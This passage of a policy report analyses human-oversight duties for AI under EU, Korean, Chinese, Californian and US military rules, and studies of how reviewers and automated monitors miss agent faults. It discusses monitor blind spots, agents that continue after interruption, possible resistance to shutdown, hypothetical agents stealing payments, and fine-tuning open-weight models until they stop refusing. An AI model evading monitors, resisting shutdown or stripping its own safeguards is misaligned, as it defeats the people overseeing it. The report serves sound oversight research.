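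This list covers three of the four practical tests from the debate over autonomous weapons (knowledge, authority and a means of stopping) but omits the fourth, time. If the system rejects 500 applicants in a second, the officer can't intervene before it finishes, though she can reverse the rejections the next day. She couldn't reverse payments that had already left the bank. Arguably, nobody can "effectively" oversee a system that acts irreversibly faster than people can react, but a provider would have preferred a clause that said how much time is enough.

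Paragraph 4 requires the provider only to enable the officer to do these things, "as appropriate and proportionate". It does not require her to do them. If she has a clear screen, good training materials and a working button but approves everything without reading it, the provider may still have complied fully.

Paragraph 5 is the exception because it requires people to act at a fixed moment. It covers remote biometric identification, such as a camera in a railway station that matches a passenger's face to a watchlist. Nobody may act on the match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have "separately verified and confirmed" it. Separate checks matter because a second checker who sees the first one's answer may just agree with it.

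However, EU or national lawmakers can lift the two-person rule for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum if they consider it disproportionate. Police and border forces are the most obvious users of such cameras, and a wrong match can lead to an arrest, so the strictest clause in Article 14 may not apply where a mistake would do the most harm.

### What the bank itself must do

The European Commission's *Article 26* requires the deployer, in this case the bank, to assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". The bank must also monitor the system and keep its automatic logs for at least six months.

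The word "support" in Article 26 could help prevent token supervision. An employee who has four seconds for 500 decisions doesn't have the support she needs, whatever her training. The bank would answer that Article 26 also preserves its freedom to organise its own staff. A regulator could reply that this freedom concerns how the bank carries out the provider's oversight measures, and that the bank isn't carrying them out if her workload makes them impossible.

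Under Article 26, the deployer must also suspend use of the system and inform the provider and the authorities if it has reason to think that the system may endanger health, safety or fundamental rights even when staff follow the instructions. This is the closest the Act comes to a duty to switch a system off, but it depends on somebody noticing the danger. The bank also gets a concession, because a financial institution fulfils the monitoring duty by following the existing EU rules on its internal governance, which legislators wrote mostly with other risks in mind.

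### The delay to 2027 and 2028

As of early December 2026, none of these duties applies yet. They were due to start for the listed uses on August 2, 2026, but the Digital Omnibus on AI (*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*), which entered into force six days before that date, postponed them to December 2, 2027. The affected uses include employment, education, credit, law enforcement and critical infrastructure, according to National Law Review.

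For AI in products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices, the new date is August 2, 2028. Under the Omnibus, most of the Act no longer applies directly to machinery. Instead, the Commission must add the high-risk requirements, including human oversight, to the machinery rules, with the same target date.

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, already restricts fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. Where it allows such a decision under a contract or with the person's consent, that person can demand that a human intervene. This helps someone who has been refused a loan, but it does little about an agent that damages a company's servers, because there may be no decision about an individual to contest.

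### Why a general-purpose agent may fall outside

Article 14 applies to high-risk systems, and whether a system is high-risk depends mainly on its intended purpose. Apart from AI in regulated products, the purpose has to be a listed use in one of eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, and justice and democratic processes. Paying invoices is not a listed use, so Article 14 would not cover the bank's payment agent, even though that agent, unlike the loan software, can steal from customers.

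A company that sells a general-purpose agent for "office work" can also try to avoid the high-risk rules by excluding the listed uses in its instructions. If a customer then uses the agent to rank job applicants, Article 25 of the Act may treat the customer as the provider, because the customer gave the system its high-risk purpose. That puts the duty to design for human oversight on a business that can't retrain the model and may not know how it works.

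In May 2026 the European Commission consulted on its *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026). The law firm Arthur Cox explains that under the draft, a provider must assess a system's intended use before putting it on the market, and a system can be high-risk even if nobody has used it yet. Several AI systems that work together count as one. The Act exempts some listed systems that do only minor or preparatory work, but another law firm, Cuatrecasas, notes that a system loses this exemption if it is part of a larger one, such as an agentic system, whose joint output materially influences a decision about an individual. A provider therefore couldn't avoid Article 14 by splitting a hiring agent into small tools that would each be exempt on their own.

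The draft also states that human involvement does not take a system off the high-risk list. In California, New York and Illinois, by contrast, a developer can argue that an employee's click puts an agent's conduct outside the statutory definition. In Europe the law requires the employee's presence, so pointing to it helps a company only if she could oversee the system properly.

The European Commission has published only a short answer about agents, on its help desk for the Act, and calls its views preliminary. It says that autonomy and tool use can be decisive when it designates a model as having systemic risk. The developer of a designated model must address that risk under Article 55, whatever customers use the model for.

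The Code of Practice describes loss of control as humans losing the ability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". A developer that signed the Code would have to consider whether the payment agent's underlying model might resist a shutdown, even though the agent itself is not high-risk. The safeguards the Code suggests include ways to identify which model is acting and tools to monitor incidents among agents. The developer must keep the model controllable, but the Code doesn't require anybody to supervise a particular agent at work, so the bank can leave the payment agent running overnight.

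*AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) concludes that agents whose behaviour drifts in ways nobody can trace cannot currently meet the Act's requirements for high-risk systems. Such drift makes it hard to provide the human oversight that Article 14 requires. If a hiring agent keeps notes on past applicants and gradually changes how it ranks new ones, an overseer who understood it in March may not understand it in June. The paper advises providers to start with a full inventory of the agent's external actions, data flows, connected systems and the people it affects. The inventory shows an overseer what she might have to stop, but not why the agent's behaviour changed.

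### South Korea and China

South Korea's AI Basic Act, which took effect on January 22, 2026, requires "human management and supervision" of high-impact AI by companies that develop AI or offer products and services built on it. High-impact AI is AI that could significantly affect life, safety or basic rights in fields such as energy, health care, hiring and lending. Unlike Article 14 of the EU AI Act, the Korean act doesn't list what the supervisor must be able to do. It also doesn't specify when the supervisor must intervene.

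The duty may cover very little for now. When the act took effect, Korean newspapers reported the science ministry's view that a service is not high-impact if a person makes the final decision. The ministry reportedly thought almost nothing on the market qualified as high-impact, except perhaps highly automated vehicles. On that view, a company could avoid the duty to supervise by having a person make the final decision, even if that person were only a token supervisor, a problem the EU draft avoids. The penalties are also small. A company that ignores a correction order faces a fine of up to 30 million won, roughly $20,000, and the government promised not to impose fines for at least the first year.

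A separate Korean duty applies to models trained with at least 10^26 operations, almost the same threshold as in the American state laws. Developers of these models must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout each model's life and set up a system for responding to safety incidents. This duty comes closer to addressing the dangers of frontier agents, but like the European Code, it doesn't require anyone to watch an agent work.

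China has no general AI statute, so the duties are spread across several laws. Article 24 of its Personal Information Protection Law, in force since November 2021, applies to anyone who processes personal data. If an automated decision has a major effect on someone, that person can demand an explanation and refuse a decision made by the machine alone, but a human has to step in only after the person objects.

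Chinese rules on recommendation algorithms, in force since March 2022, also require platforms to have mechanisms for "human intervention". The purpose is to control content. Staff must be able to change what appears on home pages and lists of trending topics, partly to promote values the state approves. The rules require that people be able to override software, much as Article 14 does, but they protect the government's interests at least as much as the user's. China's non-binding AI safety framework of September 2025 does discuss loss of control over advanced AI.

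### Dismissals in California

California's SB 947, which Governor Newsom signed on September 30, 2026, specifies much more clearly when a human must act. It applies to employers, including public bodies, but not to the companies that make the software. From July 1, 2027, under the text in CalMatters' *SB 947* (2026), an employer may not rely "solely" on an automated system to discipline or dismiss an employee. If the employer relies "primarily" on one, a human must corroborate the result before the employer uses it.

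Suppose a warehouse's software scores a packer as the slowest on her shift and recommends firing her. A manager has to check this against the underlying data or other evidence, such as her personnel file or interviews with colleagues. If he finds that the software didn't account for two weeks when her scanner was broken, the employer can't use the score. If he confirms the score, the employer must tell her in writing that it relied primarily on software and that a human reviewed the decision. She can then ask for a description of the data.

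This goes further than Article 14 in one respect, because it requires someone to do the checking, not just be able to. But the law doesn't require the manager to have any particular training, and it sets no minimum time for the review.

National Law Review's *California's 'No Robo Bosses Act'* points out that the law does not define "primarily". An employer could claim that the score was one factor among several and that no corroboration was necessary. The EU's Court of Justice faced a similar argument under the GDPR in 2023, and held that a credit score can itself be an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. A Californian court could likewise ask what the employer would have decided without the score.

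The law is meant to help employees by shifting the burden of proof once someone shows that the employer used software to make a "disciplinary or deactivation decision". The employer must then prove that it did not rely primarily on the software or that it followed the rules. But elsewhere the law refers to "disciplinary or termination" decisions. "Deactivation" appears to be left over from an earlier draft, which also covered workers whom an app can cut off. An employer might argue that the burden does not shift in a dismissal case, although that reading would make little sense given the law's purpose.

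Each violation carries a $500 civil penalty, and a court may also award punitive damages and legal fees. The law is narrower than the version Newsom vetoed in 2025, which covered hiring, promotion and independent contractors, according to National Law Review's *The Robots Are Here! California Enacts AI Restrictions For the Workplace*.

### Weapons, where the duty binds the state

Article 2(3) of the EU AI Act, as quoted by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, excludes AI systems used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes". The exclusion depends on the purpose, so it also covers targeting software that a private company builds for an army. If a police force used the same software to identify suspects, the Act could apply, because the software would no longer be used exclusively for military purposes.

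In the United States, the main rule on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09, an internal Defense Department policy last substantially revised in January 2023. It requires weapons to allow commanders and operators "to exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Senior officials must review certain autonomous weapons before development and again before fielding.

The directive does not require a person to approve each shot. A ship's defences against incoming missiles may have to fire faster than a sailor can decide, so the human judgment comes earlier, when an officer chooses where and when to switch the system to automatic. The department decides what counts as "appropriate", which depends on the weapon and the situation, and it can change the directive without asking Congress.

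Congress has said more about nuclear weapons. The defence authorization act for 2025 declares it US policy that AI should not compromise the principle of requiring "positive human actions" to carry out a president's decision to use them. Under this principle, a person must act for a launch to happen. This is stronger control than a stop button, because nothing happens if the person is absent or confused. But the provision is only a statement of policy, with no penalty and no duty on AI companies.

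### Anthropic and the Pentagon

A developer can try to require human control by contract where the law leaves the matter to the military. MeriTalk's *DOD Halts Use of Anthropic AI* reports that the Pentagon wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose, but Anthropic would not agree to its use in fully autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance. Limiting Claude to lawful uses would not have excluded all fully autonomous weapons, because Directive 3000.09 allows some weapons that select and attack targets without further human approval.

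After talks failed, the Defense Secretary, Pete Hegseth, declared the company a supply chain risk on March 3, 2026. He used two legal powers to keep its products out of defence contracts, and Anthropic challenged both. The courts reached opposite results because the two statutes define the risk differently:

- **Section 3252 of title 10** concerns the risk that an "adversary" will compromise a national security system. On August 27 a federal district court in California ruled for Anthropic and issued a permanent injunction.
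- **The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act** concerns sabotage or manipulation by "any person". On September 25 a federal appeals court, the D.C. Circuit, upheld the exclusion by two votes to one.

According to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), the government showed the appeals court that Claude had refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency and that Anthropic had said a possible operation would breach its terms. The Department of War feared that people could die if a model refused to cooperate during an operation. The majority found this fear reasonable, without finding that Anthropic meant any harm. The dissenting judge would have required malicious intent under this statute too.

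According to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA*, the majority also thought that the way Anthropic trained Claude could constrain military operations even if the company had no access to the model afterwards. The majority rejected the claim that the government was punishing Anthropic for its public statements on AI safety, and attributed the order to the company's refusal to accept a contract term.

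The ruling doesn't decide whether fully autonomous weapons are lawful or how much human judgment they need. In practice, it means a developer that insists on a limit can lose the government's business, and the military can buy from a company that doesn't insist. The department has stopped using Anthropic's products. The California injunction still blocks the broader restrictions, but it doesn't stop the department from excluding Anthropic under the other statute.

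Anthropic has asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The government opposed the request on November 18, arguing that the case raises no broadly significant legal question (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). The court had not decided by November 20. That day, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the court would probably agree to rehear the case, because it had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

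### The duties side by side

| Law | Who bears the duty | What a human must be able to do, or must do | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | Provider of a high-risk system | Understand, resist over-reliance, interpret, override and stop; two people must verify a remote biometric match, with exceptions | December 2, 2027 for listed uses; August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products |
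| EU AI Act, Article 26 | Deployer of a high-risk system | Oversee with competence, training, authority and support; the deployer must suspend use if it suspects a risk | Same dates |
| EU AI Act, Article 55, with the Code of Practice | Developer of a model with systemic risk | Direct, modify and shut down the model reliably, as part of managing loss of control | August 2025; enforceable since August 2026 |
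| South Korea's AI Basic Act | Companies that develop or offer high-impact AI | Manage and supervise it, with no list of abilities | January 22, 2026 |
| China's Personal Information Protection Law, Article 24 | Whoever processes the personal data | Explain a decision with a major effect, and reconsider it if the person refuses a fully automated one | November 1, 2021 |
| California's SB 947 | Employer | Corroborate a disciplinary or dismissal decision that relies primarily on software | July 1, 2027 |
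| US Directive 3000.09 | Defense Department | Exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over force | In force; revised January 2023 |
| US defence authorization act for 2025, nuclear provision | Federal government, as a statement of policy | Take positive action to carry out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons | December 2024 |

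## Does human oversight work when the law requires it?

Human oversight does not work reliably when the law requires it. People who oversee automated systems miss many of the systems' mistakes, often while feeling sure they have checked properly. They do better when something alerts them to a fault. Most oversight laws specify what overseers must be able to do, but don't require anyone to measure how often they succeed.

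### The assumption behind the laws

*The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) reviewed 41 laws, bills, guidance documents and manuals from around the world. Twenty restricted decisions made "solely" by a machine, as the GDPR does. Fourteen stressed that an official keeps the discretion to disagree with the algorithm. Seven required human involvement to be "meaningful", but none of them defined the word precisely.

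Green argued that none of these approaches gives reliable protection. An agency can get around a ban on "solely" automated decisions by adding a person who approves everything. Discretion helps only if people use it well, and American judges who overrode risk scores often did so to detain defendants whom the software had recommended releasing. The seven stricter policies relied on overseers to understand the system and think independently of it. But in several experiments, explanations made people trust wrong recommendations more, and people kept deferring to machines even after training and explicit instructions to check the results.

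Article 14 requires that overseers be able to resist this deference, which is called automation bias. It produces errors of omission, where a person fails to act because the machine gave no warning, and errors of commission, where a person follows the machine's bad advice despite evidence against it. In a 1999 study by Linda Skitka and colleagues, which Green cites, people doing a simulated flight task with a very reliable but imperfect computer aid missed events that people without the aid noticed.

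Most of Green's evidence concerns scores and predictions, such as whether a defendant will reoffend. An overseer can't check such a prediction when she makes the decision, but she can often test an agent's work. Green also cites a more encouraging study of a child welfare tool in Pennsylvania, where staff overrode many of its errors. His review is therefore a good reason to doubt oversight duties in general, but it doesn't establish how well people oversee agents.

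### Recruiters and lenders

One purpose of Article 14 is to prevent discrimination, and the European Commission's own research centre tested whether human oversight does this. For *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues first had 528 people in Italy and Germany solve sums, as a stand-in for a job, and play a game about repaying money, as a stand-in for a loan. They used the results to train models that predicted who would perform well.

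Then 1,411 recruitment and banking professionals each saw 12 pairs of these applicants and chose one from each pair. About a third decided alone. Another third had advice from a "fair" model that did not use gender or nationality, and the rest had advice from a "generic" model that used both and favoured men and Germans. The researchers told participants which model they had, and warned those with the generic model that relying on it could lead them to discriminate.

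The professionals followed the two models equally often. Without AI they had tended to favour women, but with the generic model they discriminated against women. The warning evidently didn't prevent this discrimination.

Participants often went against the model's advice, however. Even when the model clearly graded one applicant higher, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, and most would have earned more by always following the advice. Gaudeul and colleagues describe this as algorithm aversion, the opposite of automation bias. Participants rejected a lot of useful advice while still letting the discrimination through.

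The experiment has an important limit as a test of the law, because the researchers paid participants for choosing applicants who performed well and did not make them responsible for preventing discrimination. The results show that professionals don't correct a biased system by default, but a trained reviewer with clear instructions might do better. In follow-up interviews, participants asked for guidance on when to override the AI.

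### People overseeing agents

The most detailed recent experiment on agents, *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), gave 36 people six short programming tasks each to complete with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks, had an obvious fault that failed an automatic check in two, and had a silent fault that passed the check in the other two. Participants could read, edit and test the code, and the instructions told them that code could pass the check without meeting every requirement.

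The programmers fixed 28 of the 71 silent faults with a recorded result, or 39%. In 34 of the 43 cases where they failed, they rated their confidence in the finished code at 4 or 5 out of 5. Advanced programmers fixed 57% of the silent faults, compared with 17% for beginners, but experience with AI agents made no detectable difference.

An obvious fault made participants more careful, but perhaps not for long. They fixed 12 of 24 silent faults that came in the next task, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. Those 11 cases came from six people, so the size of the drop is uncertain.

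Participants also saw their results halfway through, and their success rate rose from 28% in the first round to 51% in the second. Feedback, practice or both may have helped, but the study had no comparison group without feedback to separate their effects.

These overseers had advantages that the bank employee with her 500 payments lacks: they worked on one small task at a time, had full authority to change the agent's work, and knew an observer was recording them. Faults were also far more common than they would be in a commercial product. However, most participants were not expert programmers, and missing an edge case in a practice exercise differs from missing an agent's break-in to a server.

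Better displays may not solve the problem. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) describes three studies of people checking an agent that uses a computer on their behalf. Participants missed small but important errors in the usual log of the agent's steps. A new display that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions helped them find errors faster and made them more confident, but had no meaningful effect on their accuracy. If a company asked its staff about the new display, they would probably say it was an improvement.

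### Why overseers fail

Over-reliance is partly reasonable, because checking takes effort and most checks find nothing. One person whom Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed before their experiment said that once the AI was doing a good job, "then I become mindless". Relying on the AI in this way usually saves time, but it leaves the person unprepared when the system goes wrong.

Vigilance also falls because serious faults are rare. In August 2026, an automated monitor at Anthropic blocked about one in every 47,000 decisions by the company's internal agents, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* A person checking those decisions by hand, at one a minute for eight hours a day, would come across one that the monitor blocked about every 98 working days, and few people could stay alert through the four and a half months of harmless decisions in between.

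Even someone who is paying attention can intervene too late. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026), which classifies the ways people lose control of agents, includes cases where the user regains control only after the important actions have begun or finished. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that people need to supervise an agent while it works, because reviewing outputs alone can't reliably catch its errors.

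An overseer's formal authority can be useless in practice. The professionals in the Commission's experiment were free to reject the AI's advice, but in the interviews they described their role as representing their employer and were unwilling to challenge its guidelines. If the bank judges its employee by how many batches she approves, she has a good reason never to press the button, even though it works.

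When something goes wrong with an automated system, people may blame the human overseer, even if the overseer had limited control over it. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls this a "moral crumple zone" (*Moral Crumple Zones*, 2019). A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, but a moral crumple zone protects the technology at the operator's expense, as EPIC, an organisation of ethnographers, explains.

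Green gives an example from Detroit, where police arrested an innocent man because of a wrong facial recognition match. The companies behind the system and the police chief blamed the officers, although the chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. The detective and a commanding officer faced discipline. They deserved some of the blame because they could have investigated properly, but the chief had chosen to give them such an unreliable tool.

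The bank employee has an even better excuse. A developer might use her click to argue that a theft falls outside the state laws' definition of unsupervised conduct, and the bank could then dismiss her for clicking. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (2025) argues that such failures are often beyond the human's control, and that lawmakers should assign responsibility according to what a person can do under each arrangement.

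### How many reviewers would 30,000 agents need?

About 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering work on Anthropic's main internal platform at any one time in August 2026, according to Soni's *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work building its next*. Suppose, using invented rates, that each agent takes 10 consequential actions an hour and a reviewer can check 60.

- Actions to check: 30,000 × 10 = 300,000 an hour.
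- Reviewers on duty: 300,000 ÷ 60 = 5,000 at any moment.
- Staff needed: a week has 168 hours and a full-time job about 40, so the company would need 4.2 people for each post, or 21,000 in total.

Ten decisions per agent per hour is probably a cautious estimate. Anthropic counted more than a billion agent decisions in August, or about 45 per agent per hour. Many must have been trivial, but checking them all would take more than 22,000 reviewers on duty at any moment.

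A minute per action is also an optimistic estimate. Participants in the programming experiment spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed a silent fault, compared with 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. Part of the difference is presumably the time the repair took. Even so, if a proper check took five minutes instead of one, the company would need 25,000 reviewers on duty. The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code* reports that code review is already a bottleneck at Anthropic.

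No company will hire reviewers on that scale, so companies have to check less or let software do most of the checking. The table compares the options. The last row uses Anthropic's reported figures, and the other rows use the invented rates.

| Arrangement | Reviewers on duty | What it gives up |
|---|---|---|
| A person checks every consequential action | 5,000 | Speed, and most of the savings from using agents |
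| A person checks a random 1% | 50 | Nearly all one-off disasters |
| A person approves only high-stakes steps, assumed to be 1 in 100 | 50 | Harm from steps that nobody classified as high-stakes |
| Software checks everything, and a person looks at each action it blocks | Fewer than 1 | Human judgment on everything the software allows |

Random sampling is good at finding repeated faults. If an agent makes the same mistake 300 times, a 1% sample has about a 95% chance of including at least one instance. But it has only a 1% chance of including a single catastrophic action, and the reviewer then has to recognise it. The reviewer may also see it too late, unless every action is held until the sample has been reviewed.

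**Approval of high-stakes steps** has people review the most important actions and gives them time to act before harm occurs. It works only if someone correctly decides in advance which steps are high-stakes. Large payments are easy to identify, but a bank's AI agent might steal small sums from thousands of customers without making any single payment that needs approval.

Only automated monitors can cover everything at this scale. Anthropic uses a monitor to check every agent action before it takes effect, usually within seconds. A second system examines the records afterwards and flags about 100,000 a week for further automated review. About 50 of those, or one in 2,000, reach a human.

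At Anthropic's reported rate, the first monitor blocks about 29 decisions an hour, few enough for one person to read. But that person would see only the actions the monitor caught. The rate could be low because the agents behave well or because the monitor misses a lot, and outsiders can't tell which from the rate alone.

### What defenders of oversight duties reply

Supporters of oversight duties can accept most of this evidence and still defend the duties. In *Humans in the Loop*, Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023) blame careless design. They criticise what they call the MABA-MABA approach, named after old engineering lists of what "men are better at" and "machines are better at". This approach wrongly assumes that adding a person to a machine combines the strengths of both, when it can just as easily combine their weaknesses. They want lawmakers to regulate the whole system of human and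 machine, starting with what the human is there to do.

An employee overseeing a bank's AI agent needs different things depending on the purpose of the oversight. To catch theft, she needs time, evidence and a manageable number of payments to review. To stop the agent in an emergency, she needs an alarm and regular practice. To hear complaints from rejected loan applicants, she mainly needs patience and the power to reopen a case. If the law requires "oversight" without specifying its purpose, the bank can hire for whichever of these jobs costs least.

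Green proposes institutional oversight instead of relying on a single reviewer. Before adopting an algorithm, a government agency would have to justify the choice in writing and show evidence that any human oversight it plans works. The agency could not use the algorithm until the public had reviewed and approved that justification. This would move responsibility from the reviewer to the people who bought the system.

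The proposal fits public agencies better than private developers, who have no voters to ask for approval. A regulator could demand the same evidence from a company, but an approval given before use could soon be out of date if the company replaces the model every few months. Continuous monitoring of outcomes would help with this, and the EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), the Commission's summary of the experiment with recruiters and lenders, calls for it.

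Defenders can also argue that imperfect oversight is still useful. The programmers fixed 39% of faults that had already passed an automatic check, and without them all of those faults would have gone through. But managers may treat a reviewer who catches two faults in five as if she caught them all, and remove other safeguards.

Adding a second reviewer, as Article 14 requires for remote biometric matches, helps less than one might expect because some faults are hard for everyone to find. In the programming experiment, the success rate was 75% on one task and 8% on another. If each reviewer had a 39% chance of catching any given fault, independently of the other, two would catch 63% between them. But if half of all faults had an 8% chance of discovery and the other half 70%, one reviewer would still catch 39% on average, while two would catch only about 53%.

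### What a testable duty would look like

A law could require companies to show that their oversight works. The simplest test is to plant known faults in an overseer's ordinary work and count how many she catches. Airport security already uses a similar test. Software adds images of weapons to X-ray scans of real luggage and records whether the screener notices them.

An auditor could test whether an employee is really checking payments by planting 100 false ones in the bank's batches over a year. An employee who approves everything unread would catch none, so the test would reveal token supervision more clearly than a debate over the word "meaningful" would. If an employee caught 80, her true detection rate would probably be between 71% and 87%. With only 10 planted payments and 8 catches, the range would be roughly 49% to 94%, which is too wide to be much use.

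Planted faults may also keep overseers alert, because they no longer go months without finding anything. If the bank stopped planting them, the measured rate would slightly overstate how well overseers then perform, so the test would have to be permanent.

A regulator would also want to know whether the human overseer adds anything. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025), an experiment on websites designed to manipulate their users, each participant did eight tasks alone and eight while overseeing an agent called Operator. A company could test this by making the same comparison and adding a third set of tasks that the agent does without supervision.

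Response time must be measured separately, from the alert until the agent stops. The result is meaningful only when compared with how fast the agent can do harm.

Stop drills would test whether the stop button works. Someone gives an unannounced order to stop the agent, preferably at night, and an observer records who responded, whether every copy of the agent stopped, and what state it left its work in. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* describes a failure in which agents carry on after the user has tried to interrupt them, which is better discovered in a drill than in an emergency.

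Companies have begun to publish some figures of their own. In September 2026, Anthropic proposed measuring its monitoring by coverage (how much activity it monitors), latency (how quickly it does so) and escalation rate (how often it refers something for further review) (Infobae, *Anthropic plantea tres mediciones para saber qué tan rápido avanza la IA*, 2026). But a monitor that examined every action instantly and recognised no dangerous ones would score perfectly on coverage and latency. Planting faults to test whether the monitor catches them would fill that gap. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) also proposes metrics for whether oversight can keep pace as AI takes over more AI research.

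Testing has its own weaknesses. A company that chose which faults to plant could choose easy ones, so an outsider should select them and keep them secret. The tests also can't include kinds of faults that nobody has thought of. Lawmakers would have to set a passing score, which should be higher for an agent that can shut down a power station than for one that books meeting rooms.

California could already enforce such a standard against any large developer that wrote one into its published framework. But a company whose reviewers caught 39% of planted faults in a test would have little reason to publish that number or a promise to improve it.

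## Which developers and models do the duties miss?

The duties miss specialised biological models and almost every firm that adapts somebody else's model. They legally apply to foreign developers, but a state would struggle to collect a fine from one. They also cover models that their developers never release, but the public learns little about those. Most of these gaps exist because legislators identify dangerous models by the computing power used to train them, and decide which companies owe the fuller duties mostly by how much money they have.

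### The thresholds

| Measure | Which models | Which companies have the fuller duties |
|---|---|---|
| California, New York and Illinois | More than 10^26 operations | Over $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year |
| EU AI Act, systemic risk | Presumed above 10^25 operations | Any developer of such a model |
| FRONTIER Act, "large" | More than 10^26 operations | Over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years |
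| FRONTIER Act, "very large" | More than 10^26 operations | Over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years |

The bill text on Representative Lori Trahan's website misprints the FRONTIER Act's figure as 10 × 26, which would be 260 operations. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from her office gives the correct figure, 10^26.

Training a model takes roughly six operations per parameter per token (a word or part of a word) of training text. A model with 500 billion parameters trained on 33 trillion tokens therefore needs 6 × 500 billion × 33 trillion, or about 10^26 operations. A developer can calculate this before training starts and so know whether the law will apply, but it can't know at that point how well the model will do on a virology exam.

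Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*, which describes a different federal bill with the same threshold, explains that the number is set high to catch frontier models and leave routine commercial AI alone. But computing power is only a rough guide to danger. A model trained with 9 × 10^25 operations falls outside the definition in the American laws, whatever it can do. The EU's lower threshold is more flexible, because a developer above it can argue that its model poses no systemic risk, and the Commission can designate a model below it as posing systemic risk.

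A fixed computing threshold also goes out of date. If developers learn to get the same results with half the computing each year, a model that needs 10^26 operations today will need about 6 × 10^24 in four years. The FRONTIER Act would let a Commerce Department official raise its thresholds but not lower them. The official would have to choose figures that include the models presenting catastrophic risk, but if a dangerous model fell below the thresholds, only Congress could lower them to include it.

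The federal bill's lower revenue threshold averages about $17 million a year, compared with $500 million in the states, so it would cover a heavily funded start-up with modest sales. However, a company must meet both the bill's revenue and spending thresholds. A company that had spent $2 billion of its investors' money and sold nothing would not be "large" under any of these texts.

A frontier developer below the state revenue threshold must still report critical safety incidents and publish a basic report with each new model, with details such as its release date and intended uses. It doesn't have to write a framework or summarise any risk assessment, so it could release a model that gives expert-level help with weapons and leave that danger out of the report.

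### A biological design model

ESM3, a protein design model that EvolutionaryScale released in 2024, took about 10^24 operations to train. That is 1% of the American threshold and below the EU's.

Lowering the threshold would not be enough to cover such models. The state laws and the FRONTIER Act apply only to foundation models, which must produce general-purpose output and adapt to a wide range of tasks. A model that only designs proteins probably does neither. The altered drug-design system that generated 40,000 potential chemical warfare agents in 2022 would fall outside the definition for the same reason.

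President Biden's executive order of October 2023 set a separate reporting threshold for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. It was 10^23 operations, a thousandth of the general threshold. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. A state that copied this approach would also have to decide whether to exempt universities, which build many of these models. New York exempts accredited colleges and universities engaged in academic research, as Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* notes, but California has no such exemption.

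One reason for leaving specialised models out is that novices can't easily use them. That reason is getting weaker because general-purpose agents, such as those Lee and colleagues tested, can choose and run biological software for a user. The laws do apply to the general-purpose model running the software, but only if it is a frontier model and contributes materially to the risk.

### A small firm that adapts an open-weight model

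Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on a smaller set of examples. All three state laws and the FRONTIER Act add the computing power used for later modifications to the amount used for the original training, so a fine-tuned version of a frontier model is arguably a frontier model too.

A firm that makes a frontier model dangerous by fine-tuning it is probably not a frontier developer itself. The FRONTIER Act defines a frontier developer as an entity that trained a frontier model "using a quantity of computing power" above the threshold, and California's definition also considers how much computing the developer itself used. Fine-tuning that costs a few thousand dollars uses far less than that. The model is still a frontier model, but nobody is responsible for the change that made it dangerous. The original developer is responsible only for its own part, which includes any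 foreseeable risk from publishing the weights.

EU duties also tend to miss small firms that modify the largest models. Under Commission guidelines from July 2025, a firm that modifies a general-purpose model normally becomes the provider of the modified version only if the modification takes more than a third of the computing used to train the original. For a model trained with 3 × 10^26 operations, that means more than 10^26 operations, which no small firm could afford.

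Developers can also stay under the threshold through distillation, which trains a smaller model on the outputs of a larger one. New York's repealed text covered models distilled from a frontier model if the computing cost more than $5 million. The current laws don't mention distillation, so they presumably cover a distilled model only if its own training uses more than 10^26 operations.

### Why safeguards do not survive a download

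When the man with the biology degree uses a hosted model, his questions go to the developer's servers. A separate program called a classifier can block his questions or the model's answers, and the developer can close his account if it notices a suspicious pattern.

If a would-be attacker downloads an open-weight model instead of using a hosted one, he can run it on his own or a rented computer without any classifier, and he has no account for the developer to close. The model's training may still make it refuse to help, but he can fine-tune it until it stops refusing. The developer can't see any of this or recall the copy. The developer could make his task harder by leaving dangerous biology out of the training data, since he would then have to supply the missing knowledge himself.

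Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by about four months. If that lag also holds for biology, an ability that companies guard with classifiers in January could be free to download by May. The laboratory trial with 153 novices took about eight months from its start in June 2025 to the publication of its results in February 2026, so open models could catch up with closed ones before the results of a similar trial on the closed models were published.

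### A foreign open-weight developer

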